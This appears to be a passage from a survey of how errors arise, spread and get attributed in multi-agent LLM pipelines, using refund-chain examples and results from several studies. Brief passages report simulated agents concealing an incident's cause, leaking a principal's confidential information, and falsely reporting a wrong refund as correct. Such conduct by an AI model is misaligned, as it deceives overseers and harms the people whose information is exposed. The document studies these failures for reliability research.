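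The miscorrection figure also counts both changes from one wrong answer to another, which leave accuracy the same, and changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which lower it. Nilayam and colleagues state that changes to right answers made up less than 2% of all changes, but their other results do not fit this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. That should have raised its accuracy by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 2. So about 9% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, or roughly four in ten of the changes. Unreadable answers could explain only a little of this gap.

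Other results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two revision methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult question sets. One method, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. The other, in which the model looks up outside evidence, corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. By the break-even formula, the first method raises accuracy if more than about 16% of the original answers are wrong, and the second if more than about 9% are.

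In 31% of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Runs with a successful repair would often have succeeded and so would not be in the sample, so this finding doesn't show that agents never repair their errors.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repair and harm in a three-stage chain that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after receiving the planner's output, and a critic receives both outputs and gives the final answer. All three stages also receive the question, so the executor and critic each have a chance to repair an earlier mistake.

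Barrak compared the answer at each stage with the answer key. The executor's answer counts as a "repair" if it is right and the planner's was wrong, and as a "harm" if it is wrong and the planner's was right. The critic's answer is compared with the executor's in the same way. If the final answer is wrong, the origin of the error is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. For example, if the planner is wrong, the executor right and the critic wrong, the origin is the critic.

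Eight combinations of three models gave the following error rates for the planner:

| Planner | Programming (PythonIO) | Exam questions (AGIEval) | Logic (LogiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 13.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 40.5% | 28.6% |

Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures began with the planner, but the rules for attributing errors favor this result. When all three stages are wrong, the rules attribute the failure to the planner, even if the executor picked a different wrong answer that it would also have picked after a perfect plan. The rules identify the first visible mistake, which may not have caused the later ones.

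The repair rates are also easy to misread, because they seem to be shares of all 789 exam questions and not of the wrong plans. Claude had the highest rate for an executor, at 10.0%, compared with 1.3% for Gemini, which matches 79 and 10 repairs out of 789. But Claude received plans from all three planners, while Gemini received none from GPT-4o, the weakest. If each planner's error rate was the same in every combination, Claude received about 160 wrong plans and repaired half of them, while Gemini received about 75 and repaired one in seven. Claude would still be the better repairer, but by a factor of less than four instead of eight.

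### Errors that make later errors more likely

If a model's error rate stays constant, its success on long tasks is easy to forecast. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs its mistakes has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of forecast, then shows that the error rate does not stay constant.

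Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task. The prompt lists words, each with a number. In every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so an old mistake does not count again in later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier errors. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is entirely correct, any loss of accuracy must come from length. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors. They use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to err more often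 after seeing its own errors. A possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not get worse, even when all their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less in chains that use reasoning models, although this part of the experiment covered only one family of models.

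Hiding older turns also helped models that didn't write out their reasoning. The most recent turns were enough for this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, as some ran out of room for text and others made new mistakes while checking. In a chain, a handoff to a stage with a fresh prompt could have the same benefit as hiding the history, since the next stage receives the result without the string of earlier mistakes.

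*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts the idea into a formula. If every earlier error adds to the risk, the error rate at step t is roughly

q(t) = q(1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate at step 50 would be about 11%. The formula is only a sketch, which the paper does not fit to data, and it breaks down as the rate approaches 100%.

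Evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a mistake may be reacting to the first one, or may have the same weakness each time. The only way to tell which is to change the history, as Sinha and colleagues did in the sums task.

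### The same claim under a different label

Chat models receive input as messages labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. When one agent passes a conclusion to another, the first model's own reasoning reaches the second under a different label. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether the label affects error correction by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. In its opening example, a model leaves "1 + 1 is 3" uncorrected in its own answer but corrects it when the user says it.

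In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the more controlled experiment mentioned in the previous section. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only tasks where the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either with nothing added or with an exact copy of the claim in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. They counted a response as a correction only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

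In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task type, at least one of these labels significantly raised the correction rate. The largest gain was for Llama 3.3 70B on logic puzzles, where the rate rose from 0% to 93% when the claim came in a user message.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate of Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory label. This suggests that the copy didn't help just by pointing to the error. General warnings that earlier steps might be wrong did little or made things worse.

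The labels had much less effect on the final answers, and the changes were not statistically significant. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling made it more visible that they had detected an error but did not clearly lead them to correct more errors. The samples were also small, about 30 tasks per combination, and by design included only errors that the model had first let pass.

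In a second experiment, the label did affect final answers. Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and added a wrong claim. The model adopted the claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, tool or memory. The rate rose from 3.3% to 70% when one added sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it. A developer who tells a stage to rely on the previous stage's output may therefore be removing that stage's best chance of stopping an error.

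### How the layout affects which errors get through

Whether an error reaches the final answer also depends on how the stages are connected. Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents without changing the agents.

In the *sequential* layout, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In the *hierarchical* layout, a supervisor delegates the task to the worker, receives the evidence and decides. The *flat* layout is the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. When messages were damaged, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

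The extra line explains almost all of the difference. When the message carrying the worker's evidence to the verifier was lost, the direct line still delivered a copy, and success was 66.5 points higher than in the sequential layout. When the damage happened before the worker had its evidence, both lines carried the same problem, and the difference was less than one point.

The overall figures overstate the flat layout's general advantage, because five of the six kinds of damage in the main experiment affected the handoff that the direct line bypasses. The figures also concern errors introduced in transit. If the worker itself misreads a page, it sends the same misreading down both lines. In a smaller test where the damage reached every path, the flat layout failed in all 18 runs.

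A worker can also recover lost information by looking it up again. In the website administration tasks, the worker used its tools in a loop. A tool result got lost in 110 runs with one model. In 82 of these, the worker obtained the data again in a later step, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which it did not obtain the data again failed.

A spare path is less useful against errors that look like normal messages. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message but left it readable, 76% of the resulting failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of a problem. When the worker's evidence never arrived, none of the failures were silent. The flat layout prevented many of the obvious failures but few of the silent ones, so 52% of its remaining failures were silent, compared with 19% in the sequential layout. Some of these runs ended with the right answer and counted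 as failures only because they lacked the evidence the task required.

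## Errors that arise only from the interaction of stages

In the clashing instructions case, the reader and the calculator both follow their instructions, but the customer gets 80 euros instead of 60 because the two sets of instructions conflict.

Researchers use the word "interaction" in at least three senses, which pick out different failures.

### Three definitions that disagree

Under the *specification definition*, the one used so far, an interaction error is a system failure that occurs even though every stage met its own specification and the system's inputs were sound. Under the *joint-repair definition*, it is a failure that no single correction can fix but a combination of corrections can. Under the *additivity definition*, two changes interact if the effect of making both differs from the sum of their separate effects.

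The clashing instructions satisfy the specification definition but not the joint-repair definition, because changing either instruction is enough to produce the correct refund.

Conversely, a failure that only a joint repair fixes can consist of two ordinary local errors in the same run. Suppose the shop splits the reading between two model calls, one that looks up the price and one that reads the policy, and both pass their results to the calculator. The price call returns 90 euros instead of 80, the policy call misses the fee, and the chain answers 90. Correcting only the price gives 80 euros, correcting only the fee gives 67.50, and correcting both gives the right answer, 60.

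In a third case, the reader misreads the policy and reports no fee. A checker is given the policy and told to compare the message with it, but approves the message. Correcting either the reader or the checker gives 60 euros. The error doesn't meet the specification definition, because both stages broke their specifications, or the joint-repair definition, because correcting one stage is enough.

| Case | Every stage met its specification | Only a joint repair works | Effects don't add up |
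|---|---|---|---|
| Clashing instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong price and missed fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misreading and missed check | No | No | Yes |

The additivity definition covers all three cases, but also many that nobody would call errors. If a chain needs two stages to be right, and each is independently right 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. Raising one stage to 90% adds 8 percentage points, and raising both adds 17. Because 17 is more than 8 plus 8, the definition counts the two improvements as interacting, even though they are unrelated.

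The size of the interaction also depends on what one measures. In the case of the wrong price and missed fee, neither correction alone produces a success, so the whole improvement in the success rate seems to come from the interaction. The interaction is much smaller when measured in euros. Correcting the price lowers the refund by 10 euros, correcting the fee lowers it by 22.50, and correcting both lowers it by 30, close to the 32.50 that the separate effects add up to.

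### Why a score for each correction is not enough

Suppose a developer can make two corrections to a failed run. Let v be 1 if the chain succeeds and 0 if it fails. We write v(0) for the result with no correction, v(1) and v(2) for the results with only the first or only the second, and v(12) for the result with both.

One way to turn these results into a score for each correction is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It is the average amount that a correction adds, taken over every order in which the developer could make the corrections. With two corrections, the value of the first is

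½[v(1) − v(0)] + ½[v(12) − v(2)]

The *interaction term* measures how much the two corrections achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0)

| Case | v(0) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Shapley value of each | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price and missed fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Misreading and missed check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
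| Clashing instructions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When the chain needs both corrections, each one adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. When either correction is enough, each adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a developer who has only these averages can't tell whether to make both changes or just one. The interaction term distinguishes the cases because it is +1 when the chain needs both corrections and −1 when either is enough.

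With the clashing instructions, changing both leads to a refund of 45 euros, so v(12) is 0. Each correction then has a Shapley value of 0, as if neither instruction mattered, although changing either one alone would have fixed the refund.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that simpler scores do worse. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which estimates the values by re-running an agent many times, considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step while the other stays wrong prevents the failure, so the two effects add up to 2. Correcting either step when the other is already right makes no difference, so the effects add up to 0. The Shapley values add up to 1, the size of the total effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in scores that measure how much worse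 a system does without a given agent. If two agents do identical work, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear worthless.

These are good reasons to use Shapley values to divide credit or blame. But a person repairing a chain needs to know which changes would work, and they can't learn that from an even split.

The interaction term is hard to estimate precisely in a sampled system. There, v is a success rate that the developer has to estimate, and the term combines the sampling errors of four such estimates. If each rate is near 50% and comes from 100 runs, it has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the interaction term has a standard error of 10.

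In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an agent (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). In one test, the agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer questions that require facts from several documents, with scores from 0 to 1. With tools alone it scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding self-reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. Adding both lowered it by only 0.013, to 0.271, which gives an interaction term of +0.126. When Liu repeated these tests with ten random seeds, the average scores gave a term of only +0.045.

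Interactions also had a small effect overall. A model that added up the separate effects of the five parts explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, and it predicted left-out combinations better than a model with a term for every pair of parts.

### Searching for minimal repair sets

One can list the combinations of corrections that work instead of scoring each correction. A *minimal repair set* is a set of corrections that restores success, but no smaller part of it does. The wrong price and missed fee have one minimal repair set, which contains both corrections. The misreading and missed check have two, with one correction in each.

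Nushi and colleagues had already tried joint as well as single fixes on their image-captioning system. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, set out to recover every minimal repair set of one or two corrections. Their method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, starts from a graph of the failed run, in which each message or action is a point and an arrow shows that one depended on another. It also needs a correct version of every message that it might replace. The search has four steps:

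1. Replay the run unchanged, to confirm that it still fails.
2. Discard every message from which no path of arrows leads to the failure.
3. Replay the run with each remaining message corrected by itself, and keep the corrections that work.
4. Replay it with pairs of corrections, and keep the pairs that work. Skip any pair that contains a correction that already works alone.

The search considers a pair of messages only if they come from different agents, neither influenced the other, and both affect the same later step. The wrong price and the missed fee qualify because the two calls work separately and the calculator combines their messages.

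Li and colleagues first tested the search on artificial workflows without a language model. In these workflows, one agent passes work to two others, and a fourth combines their results, using simple operations on whole numbers. There were 30 cases in which one message needed correcting, 30 in which two did, and 30 in which correcting either of two messages was enough. Each case had 6 to 14 messages to consider, some of them irrelevant. A method got a case right only if it listed exactly the right minimal repair sets.

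| Method | Share right, both corrections needed | Share right, all 90 cases | Average replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single corrections and all pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 56.3 |
| Graph-Constrained Joint Replay | 1.000 | 1.000 | 25.3 |
| Single corrections only | 0.000 | 0.667 | 10.7 |
| Two highest Shapley values | 1.000 | 0.333 | 3,285.3 |

Replaying one correction at a time did not work in any case that needed two corrections, because the chain still failed on each replay. The Shapley method always returned a pair, so it was right only when the chain needed both corrections.

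A smaller test used a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined their answers. A calculator program gave the solvers correct results, and Li and colleagues then corrupted the number that one or both solvers sent on. The search found the right repairs in all 24 cases, using an average of 10 model calls, compared with 21 for an exhaustive search. Single corrections again failed in all eight cases that needed two. A language model that read the record without replaying anything also failed in those eight cases.

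The perfect scores are weak evidence about real failures. When replay outcomes are fixed, the search always finds every minimal repair set among its candidates, and Li and colleagues built the 90 cases so that the candidates would include the repairs. The useful findings are that the search saved replays and that the simpler methods failed.

The method also depends on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the arrows at random, the share of cases the method got right fell from 1.000 to 0.552. Real records can easily have such gaps, for example if one agent changes a shared file and the record doesn't show which agents read it later.

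A more basic limit is that the search needs known correct messages. Li and colleagues had them because they introduced the errors themselves. After a real failure, someone would have to write a correct version of each suspect message, and anyone who could do that would already know much of what the search is meant to find.

The search does not consider pairs of messages in which one influenced the other. Suppose the reader reports a fee of 10% instead of 25%, and the calculator then ignores fees. The chain needs both corrections, but the search skips this pair because the reader's message feeds into the calculator. On 30 artificial cases of this type, the search returned no answer.

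All of the errors in these tests were corrupted messages, so they were local errors or damage in transit, and none was an interaction error under the specification definition. In the clashing instructions case, replacing the reader's gross price with a net one would correct the refund, so the search would report changing the reader's message as a repair, even though the reader had followed its instructions. To find the other repair, the developer would have to let the search change the calculator's instructions too. Even then, the search would list the two repairs as alternatives without testing them together, so it would not warn the developer that making both produces a refund of 45 euros.

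### What a handoff loses when every stage follows its prompt

A handoff between stages can reduce accuracy even when neither stage makes an error. For example, a chain might be given the problem "Ann has 12 apples, three more than Ben. How many do they have together?" If the first stage is prompted only for the quantities and the question, it may correctly pass on "12, 3, total number of apples". The next stage, which never sees the problem, may reasonably add the two numbers and answer 15, when the correct answer is 21.

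Bu and colleagues measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. In their *strict* version, only the first stage receives the problem, while in the *full* version, the later stages receive it too. Both versions use the same model, stages, prompts and output length limits. The "decomposition tax" is the accuracy of the full version minus that of the strict one.

They tested 21 open models on 200 maths problems from each of two sets, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. The largest tax in the main analysis was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version, 55.5% in the full version and 79.5% in a single call. With the same four stages, 17 of the 20 models had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

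The full version also gives the model more text to read, and the extra text alone might help. To test this on GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues gave three models a version of the problem with nearly all its words blanked out. This version added at least 60% as much text as the real problem but recovered none of the lost accuracy.

Much of the tax depends on what the sending stage's prompt asks for. A *condensing* prompt asks for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". A *preserving* prompt adds "every relationship stated between them". Bu and colleagues also varied whether the sender had to write a list or prose. For gemma-3-12B in a three-stage pipeline on MATH-500, the four combinations gave the following taxes:

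| Prompt | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Condensing | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

Writing a list adds 2.5 points to the lowest tax, and leaving out the relationships adds 7. Doing both adds 32 points, which is 22.5 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess is the interaction term. A likely reason for it is that prose tends to include some relationships even when nobody asks for them, while a bare list doesn't. Across nine models, the interaction term averaged 11 points (Bu and colleagues report half of this because they define the term differently). It was much smaller for the three newest models, between −1 and 6 points.

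The receiving stage also matters. Bu and colleagues compared a *committed* receiver, which had to output only the expressions to compute, with a *re-deriving* one, which could reason step by step first. The committed receiver raised the average tax for 10 of 11 models on each set of problems. They then predicted that in a new pipeline only committed receivers would lose accuracy. The prediction failed on all four models they tested, because the re-deriving stage lost more accuracy than the committed one on each. With gemma-3-12B, the re-deriving stage lost 46 points and the committed stage lost 9. This may be because the re-deriving stage did most of the solving, so it had more use for the missing information.

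A developer can repair such a loss on either side of the handoff. Adding the relationships to the list prompt reduced the accuracy loss for all nine models on MATH-500, and for gemma-3-12B it fell from 36.5 points to 7. In a pipeline with a single condensing handoff, showing the problem again to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that gemma-3-12B had lost. Showing the problem to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points, because that stage still passed on only what its prompt specified.

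As with the clashing instructions, there are two possible repairs, so neither one identifies a single stage as the source of the error. The total tax measures more than interaction errors. Bu and colleagues introduced no faults, but the stages still made mistakes of their own, and a later stage that sees the original problem can correct some of them. The comparison between prompts is better evidence of interaction errors because the prompts differ only in what the sender was supposed to pass on.

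These figures come from maths problems under a strict form of isolation, and many real pipelines pass on more information. The tax was smaller in all four comparisons on the only other task that Bu and colleagues could measure properly.

Some errors at handoffs are local errors rather than interaction errors. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined messages between agents in 824 execution logs and sorted the errors into four types. The most common, at 36.8%, was a wrong fact or malformed result that the next agent treated as true, which is usually a local error of the sender. The others were missing details (29.1%), names or references that the two agents understood differently (27.3%), and tasks given to an unsuitable agent (6.8%). Missing details and confused references are interaction errors only if the sender was not required to include or clarify them.

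### Rules that belong to no single agent

Some requirements apply to a whole team without being part of any one agent's job. *Dittany* (2026) describes teams in which each agent finishes its assigned work but part of the user's request is unanswered. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) studied a clearer case, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its commands, but no agent was responsible for the total, and the team went over budget in all five runs. The team still went over in four of five runs when Heng showed the agents a live count, and could not go over when the harness refused the 21st command.

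Five runs per condition is a small sample, but simple arithmetic shows how the problem can arise. If 10 units remain and two agents each check that they may spend 6, both checks are correct, but together the agents spend 12. With a live count, though, an agent that knows the limit, can see that the budget is gone and still runs another command has arguably made a local error rather than an interaction error.

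Requirements can also conflict in ways that comparing two stages at a time would not reveal. Suppose the reader and the calculator must use the same price basis (gross or net), as must the calculator and the letter writer, but the letter writer and the reader must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. Heng shows that checking pairs is enough when the links between agents form a tree, as in a simple pipeline, but can miss contradictions when the links form a loop.

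For requirements of this "same or different" type, finding a contradiction is quick even in a large network. Finding the smallest number of changes that would remove it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Detecting that a group of agents is inconsistent may therefore be far easier than deciding what to change.

Responsibility is harder still to assign when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent represented a different person or organisation, its *principal*, and had its own documents, tools and instructions, which the other agents could not see. The principals' interests were sometimes shared and sometimes opposed. The study identified 20 types of failure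 in four categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | An agent never contacts the one that holds a document it needs |
| Grounding and record consistency | Two agents file records that disagree where the rules require a match |
| Verification | An agent relies on another's factual claim without checking it |
| Conduct and fidelity | An agent reveals its principal's private information to the other side |

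Many of these are local errors. In one legal task, an agent wrote that an expert report had not been provided, but it had never asked the agent on its contact list that had the report. Others are closer to interaction errors. In a simulated security incident, the lead agent had private instructions to cover up the cause, and it withheld the record that would have settled the matter. The forensics agent reported only what its own evidence supported. Both agents filed records that passed validation, but the records gave conflicting accounts of where the incident had come from. Whether the lead agent made an error depends on whether we judge it by its principal's instructions or by the purpose of the investigation.

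Checks of the outcome can miss errors made earlier. In a dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, but one of them had disclosed confidential information along the way.

Private information also makes errors harder to attribute, because each party sees only part of the record. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that when an agent wrongly says a document is missing, an outsider can't tell whether it was mistaken or lying without the logs of what each agent did. No agent in their runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so such claims usually went unchallenged. Their categories come largely from automated tagging, with human checks of the important cases, and they make no claim about how common each failure is.

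### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", as quoted in the trade magazine *Control*. Her 2004 paper proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* explains that the older approach traces an accident back through the events that led to it until it reaches a root cause. This works well if a component broke, but not if all the components worked as designed. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control, so an investigator asks which limits on the system's behaviour were not enforced.

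So more reliable components don't prevent such accidents. A better calculator would more faithfully follow the instruction to treat prices as net. Heng's budget experiment fits Leveson's approach, because a control in the harness stopped the overspending.

Some mismatches between two components are errors in only one of them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a ground software file supplied thruster data in English units where metric units were needed. The mismatch resembles the one between gross and net prices, but the investigation board named the failure to use metric units in that file as the root cause, which places the error in one component. That verdict is right if the specification called for metric units. If nobody had specified the units, both components could have met their specifications.

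*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

Some evidence suggests that individual mistakes are a poor guide to which runs fail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between language models with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. Coordination errors appeared in 53% of the failed debates and 14% of the successful ones. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, but part of this difference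 is true by definition, because a debate in which the models recover from their mistakes ends with the right answer. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, though they measure only whether such errors occurred, not how serious they were.

### Whether every interaction error is a design error

One could object that no error comes from interaction alone, because whoever wrote the conflicting instructions could have noticed that one specifies gross prices while the other is written for net prices. If we count the developer as a stage whose output is the specifications, the developer made a local error and the chain only passed it on.

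Studies of real systems give this objection some support. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports, based on work by Cemri and colleagues, that about 42% of failures in multi-agent systems came from specification and system design and about 37% from misalignment between agents. Heng's main recommendation, to name an owner for every rule that spans several agents, is also advice to designers.

The objection is right about who was responsible for the wrong refund, but it doesn't identify which instruction the developer should change, and neither is wrong by itself. An instruction to report gross prices works with a calculator that expects them. Someone who reviewed the two instructions separately would miss the problem, as would someone who tested the two stages separately. If we attribute the error to the design instead of the run, it is still an interaction error, but between two specifications.

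Some systems also have no single designer. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each side writes its own agent's instructions, and neither is responsible for making the two sets compatible. There may be no third party responsible for setting common rules either.

Even a single designer may have no way to foresee the problem. By the standard for stages, a designer makes a local error only if the available information was correct and sufficient. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one cannot tell from a system's architectural specification alone which types of failure are most likely. Bu and colleagues had studied their pipelines in detail but still wrongly predicted which stage of a new one would lose accuracy. Calling every such loss a design error means judging the design by its outcome.

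The objection has a practical use. Since an error's class depends on how the specifications are written, a developer can turn interaction errors into local ones by rewriting the specifications. If every amount in the refund chain must be labeled "gross" or "net", and the calculator must read the label, testing stages individually can find any further mix-up.

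## Which step counts as the origin

Two investigators can agree on everything that happened in a failed run and still name different steps as the origin of the failure. One may mean the first mistake, and the other the last step at which anyone could have prevented the failure. Studies of where errors begin use several such definitions, so their results are hard to compare.

### One failed run, step by step

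Suppose the shop gives the whole refund to a single agent. The item again cost 80 euros and the fee is 25%, so the run succeeds if the customer receives 60 euros. The table shows a failed run of ten steps. The last column gives the chance of success after each step, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued from that point many times. It starts at 0.80 because this agent fails a fifth of such tasks.

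| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.80 |
| 1 | Misspells the customer's name in a private note | 0.80 |
| 2 | Assumes, without checking, that no fee applies | 0.50 |
| 3 | Opens the order | 0.50 |
| 4 | Looks up the customer's bank details | 0.50 |
| 5 | Reads the policy, which lists the fee, and ignores it | 0.35 |
| 6 | Prepares a payment of 80 euros | 0.35 |
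| 7 | Sends the payment, which nobody can reverse | 0 |
| 8 | Closes the return | 0 |
| 9 | Updates the stock list | 0 |
| 10 | Reports that 80 euros was the correct refund | 0 |

Seven definitions of the origin lead to four different steps:

| Definition | Step | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| First deviation of any kind | 1 | Counting careless mistakes |
| First deviation that matters | 2 | Preventing similar failures |
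| Decisive step (earliest correction that would have worked) | 2 | Finding one change that would have saved the run |
| Step with the largest loss | 7 | Deciding where a safeguard would protect the most |
| Point of no return | 7 | Stopping runs that can no longer succeed |
| Last chance to rescue the run | 7 | Deciding how late somebody can still step in |
| Symptom | 10 | Detecting that the run has failed |

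The origin is easiest to define as the first deviation of any kind, but that deviation may have nothing to do with the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses this definition, and its collection includes some runs that succeeded despite a mistake and others that failed without any single decisive mistake. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found that 71% of successful runs by coding agents had recovered from at least one error.

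Step 7 is both the point of no return and the last chance to rescue the run here, but these can be different steps. If the agent never reconsidered after ignoring the policy, its own chance of success would already be 0 after step 5, though a person could still block the payment at step 7.

Restarting a failed run from a saved state involves a trade-off between these points. Restarting just before the payment repeats little work, but the agent still acts as if no fee applies and has only a 35% chance of success. Restarting before step 2 repeats more work but restores the chance to 80%. The agent recovery method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore looks for the latest saved state from before the agent committed to the failing course.

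### Failures without a main step

The losses in a failed run add up to its starting chance of success, so one can divide responsibility among the steps. In the refund run, the wrong assumption accounts for 0.30 of the 0.80 (about 38%), the ignored policy for 0.15 (19%) and the payment for 0.35 (44%).

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, calculated such shares for 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They estimated the agent's chance of success by restarting it from many points in each run. They call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and an *erosion* otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and 20 cliffs and 40 erosions with a smaller model. By this rule the refund run is an erosion, so naming any one step as its origin leaves out more than half of the loss.

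In 81% of the 47 runs, the agent was only reading something at the step with the largest loss, though reading also made up 75% of all steps. In 35 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first change to the code. The point of no return came a median of six steps later.

These chances depend on the agent and on how many steps it has left. A better agent might recover from the same position, so a point of no return for one agent may not be one for another.

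### The earliest correction that would have worked

Most attribution research looks for the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined it formally in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and labelled it in Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The test is to imagine replacing the agent's action at one step with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps as they were and changing the later ones "to ensure correctness". If the run would then succeed, the step contains a decisive error. If several steps pass, the earliest is the decisive one.

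Taken literally, this definition makes the misspelled name the origin. If the spelling is corrected and every later step goes right, the customer receives 60 euros, so the correction counts as a fix. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has the same problem, because its definition also lets the rest of the run go right.

A more useful test lets the agent continue after a correction and measures whether its chance of success rises. Correcting the spelling leaves the chance at 0.80, while correcting the assumption raises it from 0.50 to about 0.80 or more. Step 2 is therefore the decisive step. Correcting the payment would have been more reliable, since an agent that pays 60 euros has succeeded, but under the definition, the earlier step counts as decisive.

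Human labels may not follow the formal definition closely. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Who&When and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues write that when several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most severe ones, which can be subjective. The most severe mistake may not be the earliest one that passes the definition's test.

Other work, such as *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), defines the decisive error as the action that makes failure inevitable. In the refund run, that action is the payment, because the agent still had an even chance of succeeding after its wrong assumption.

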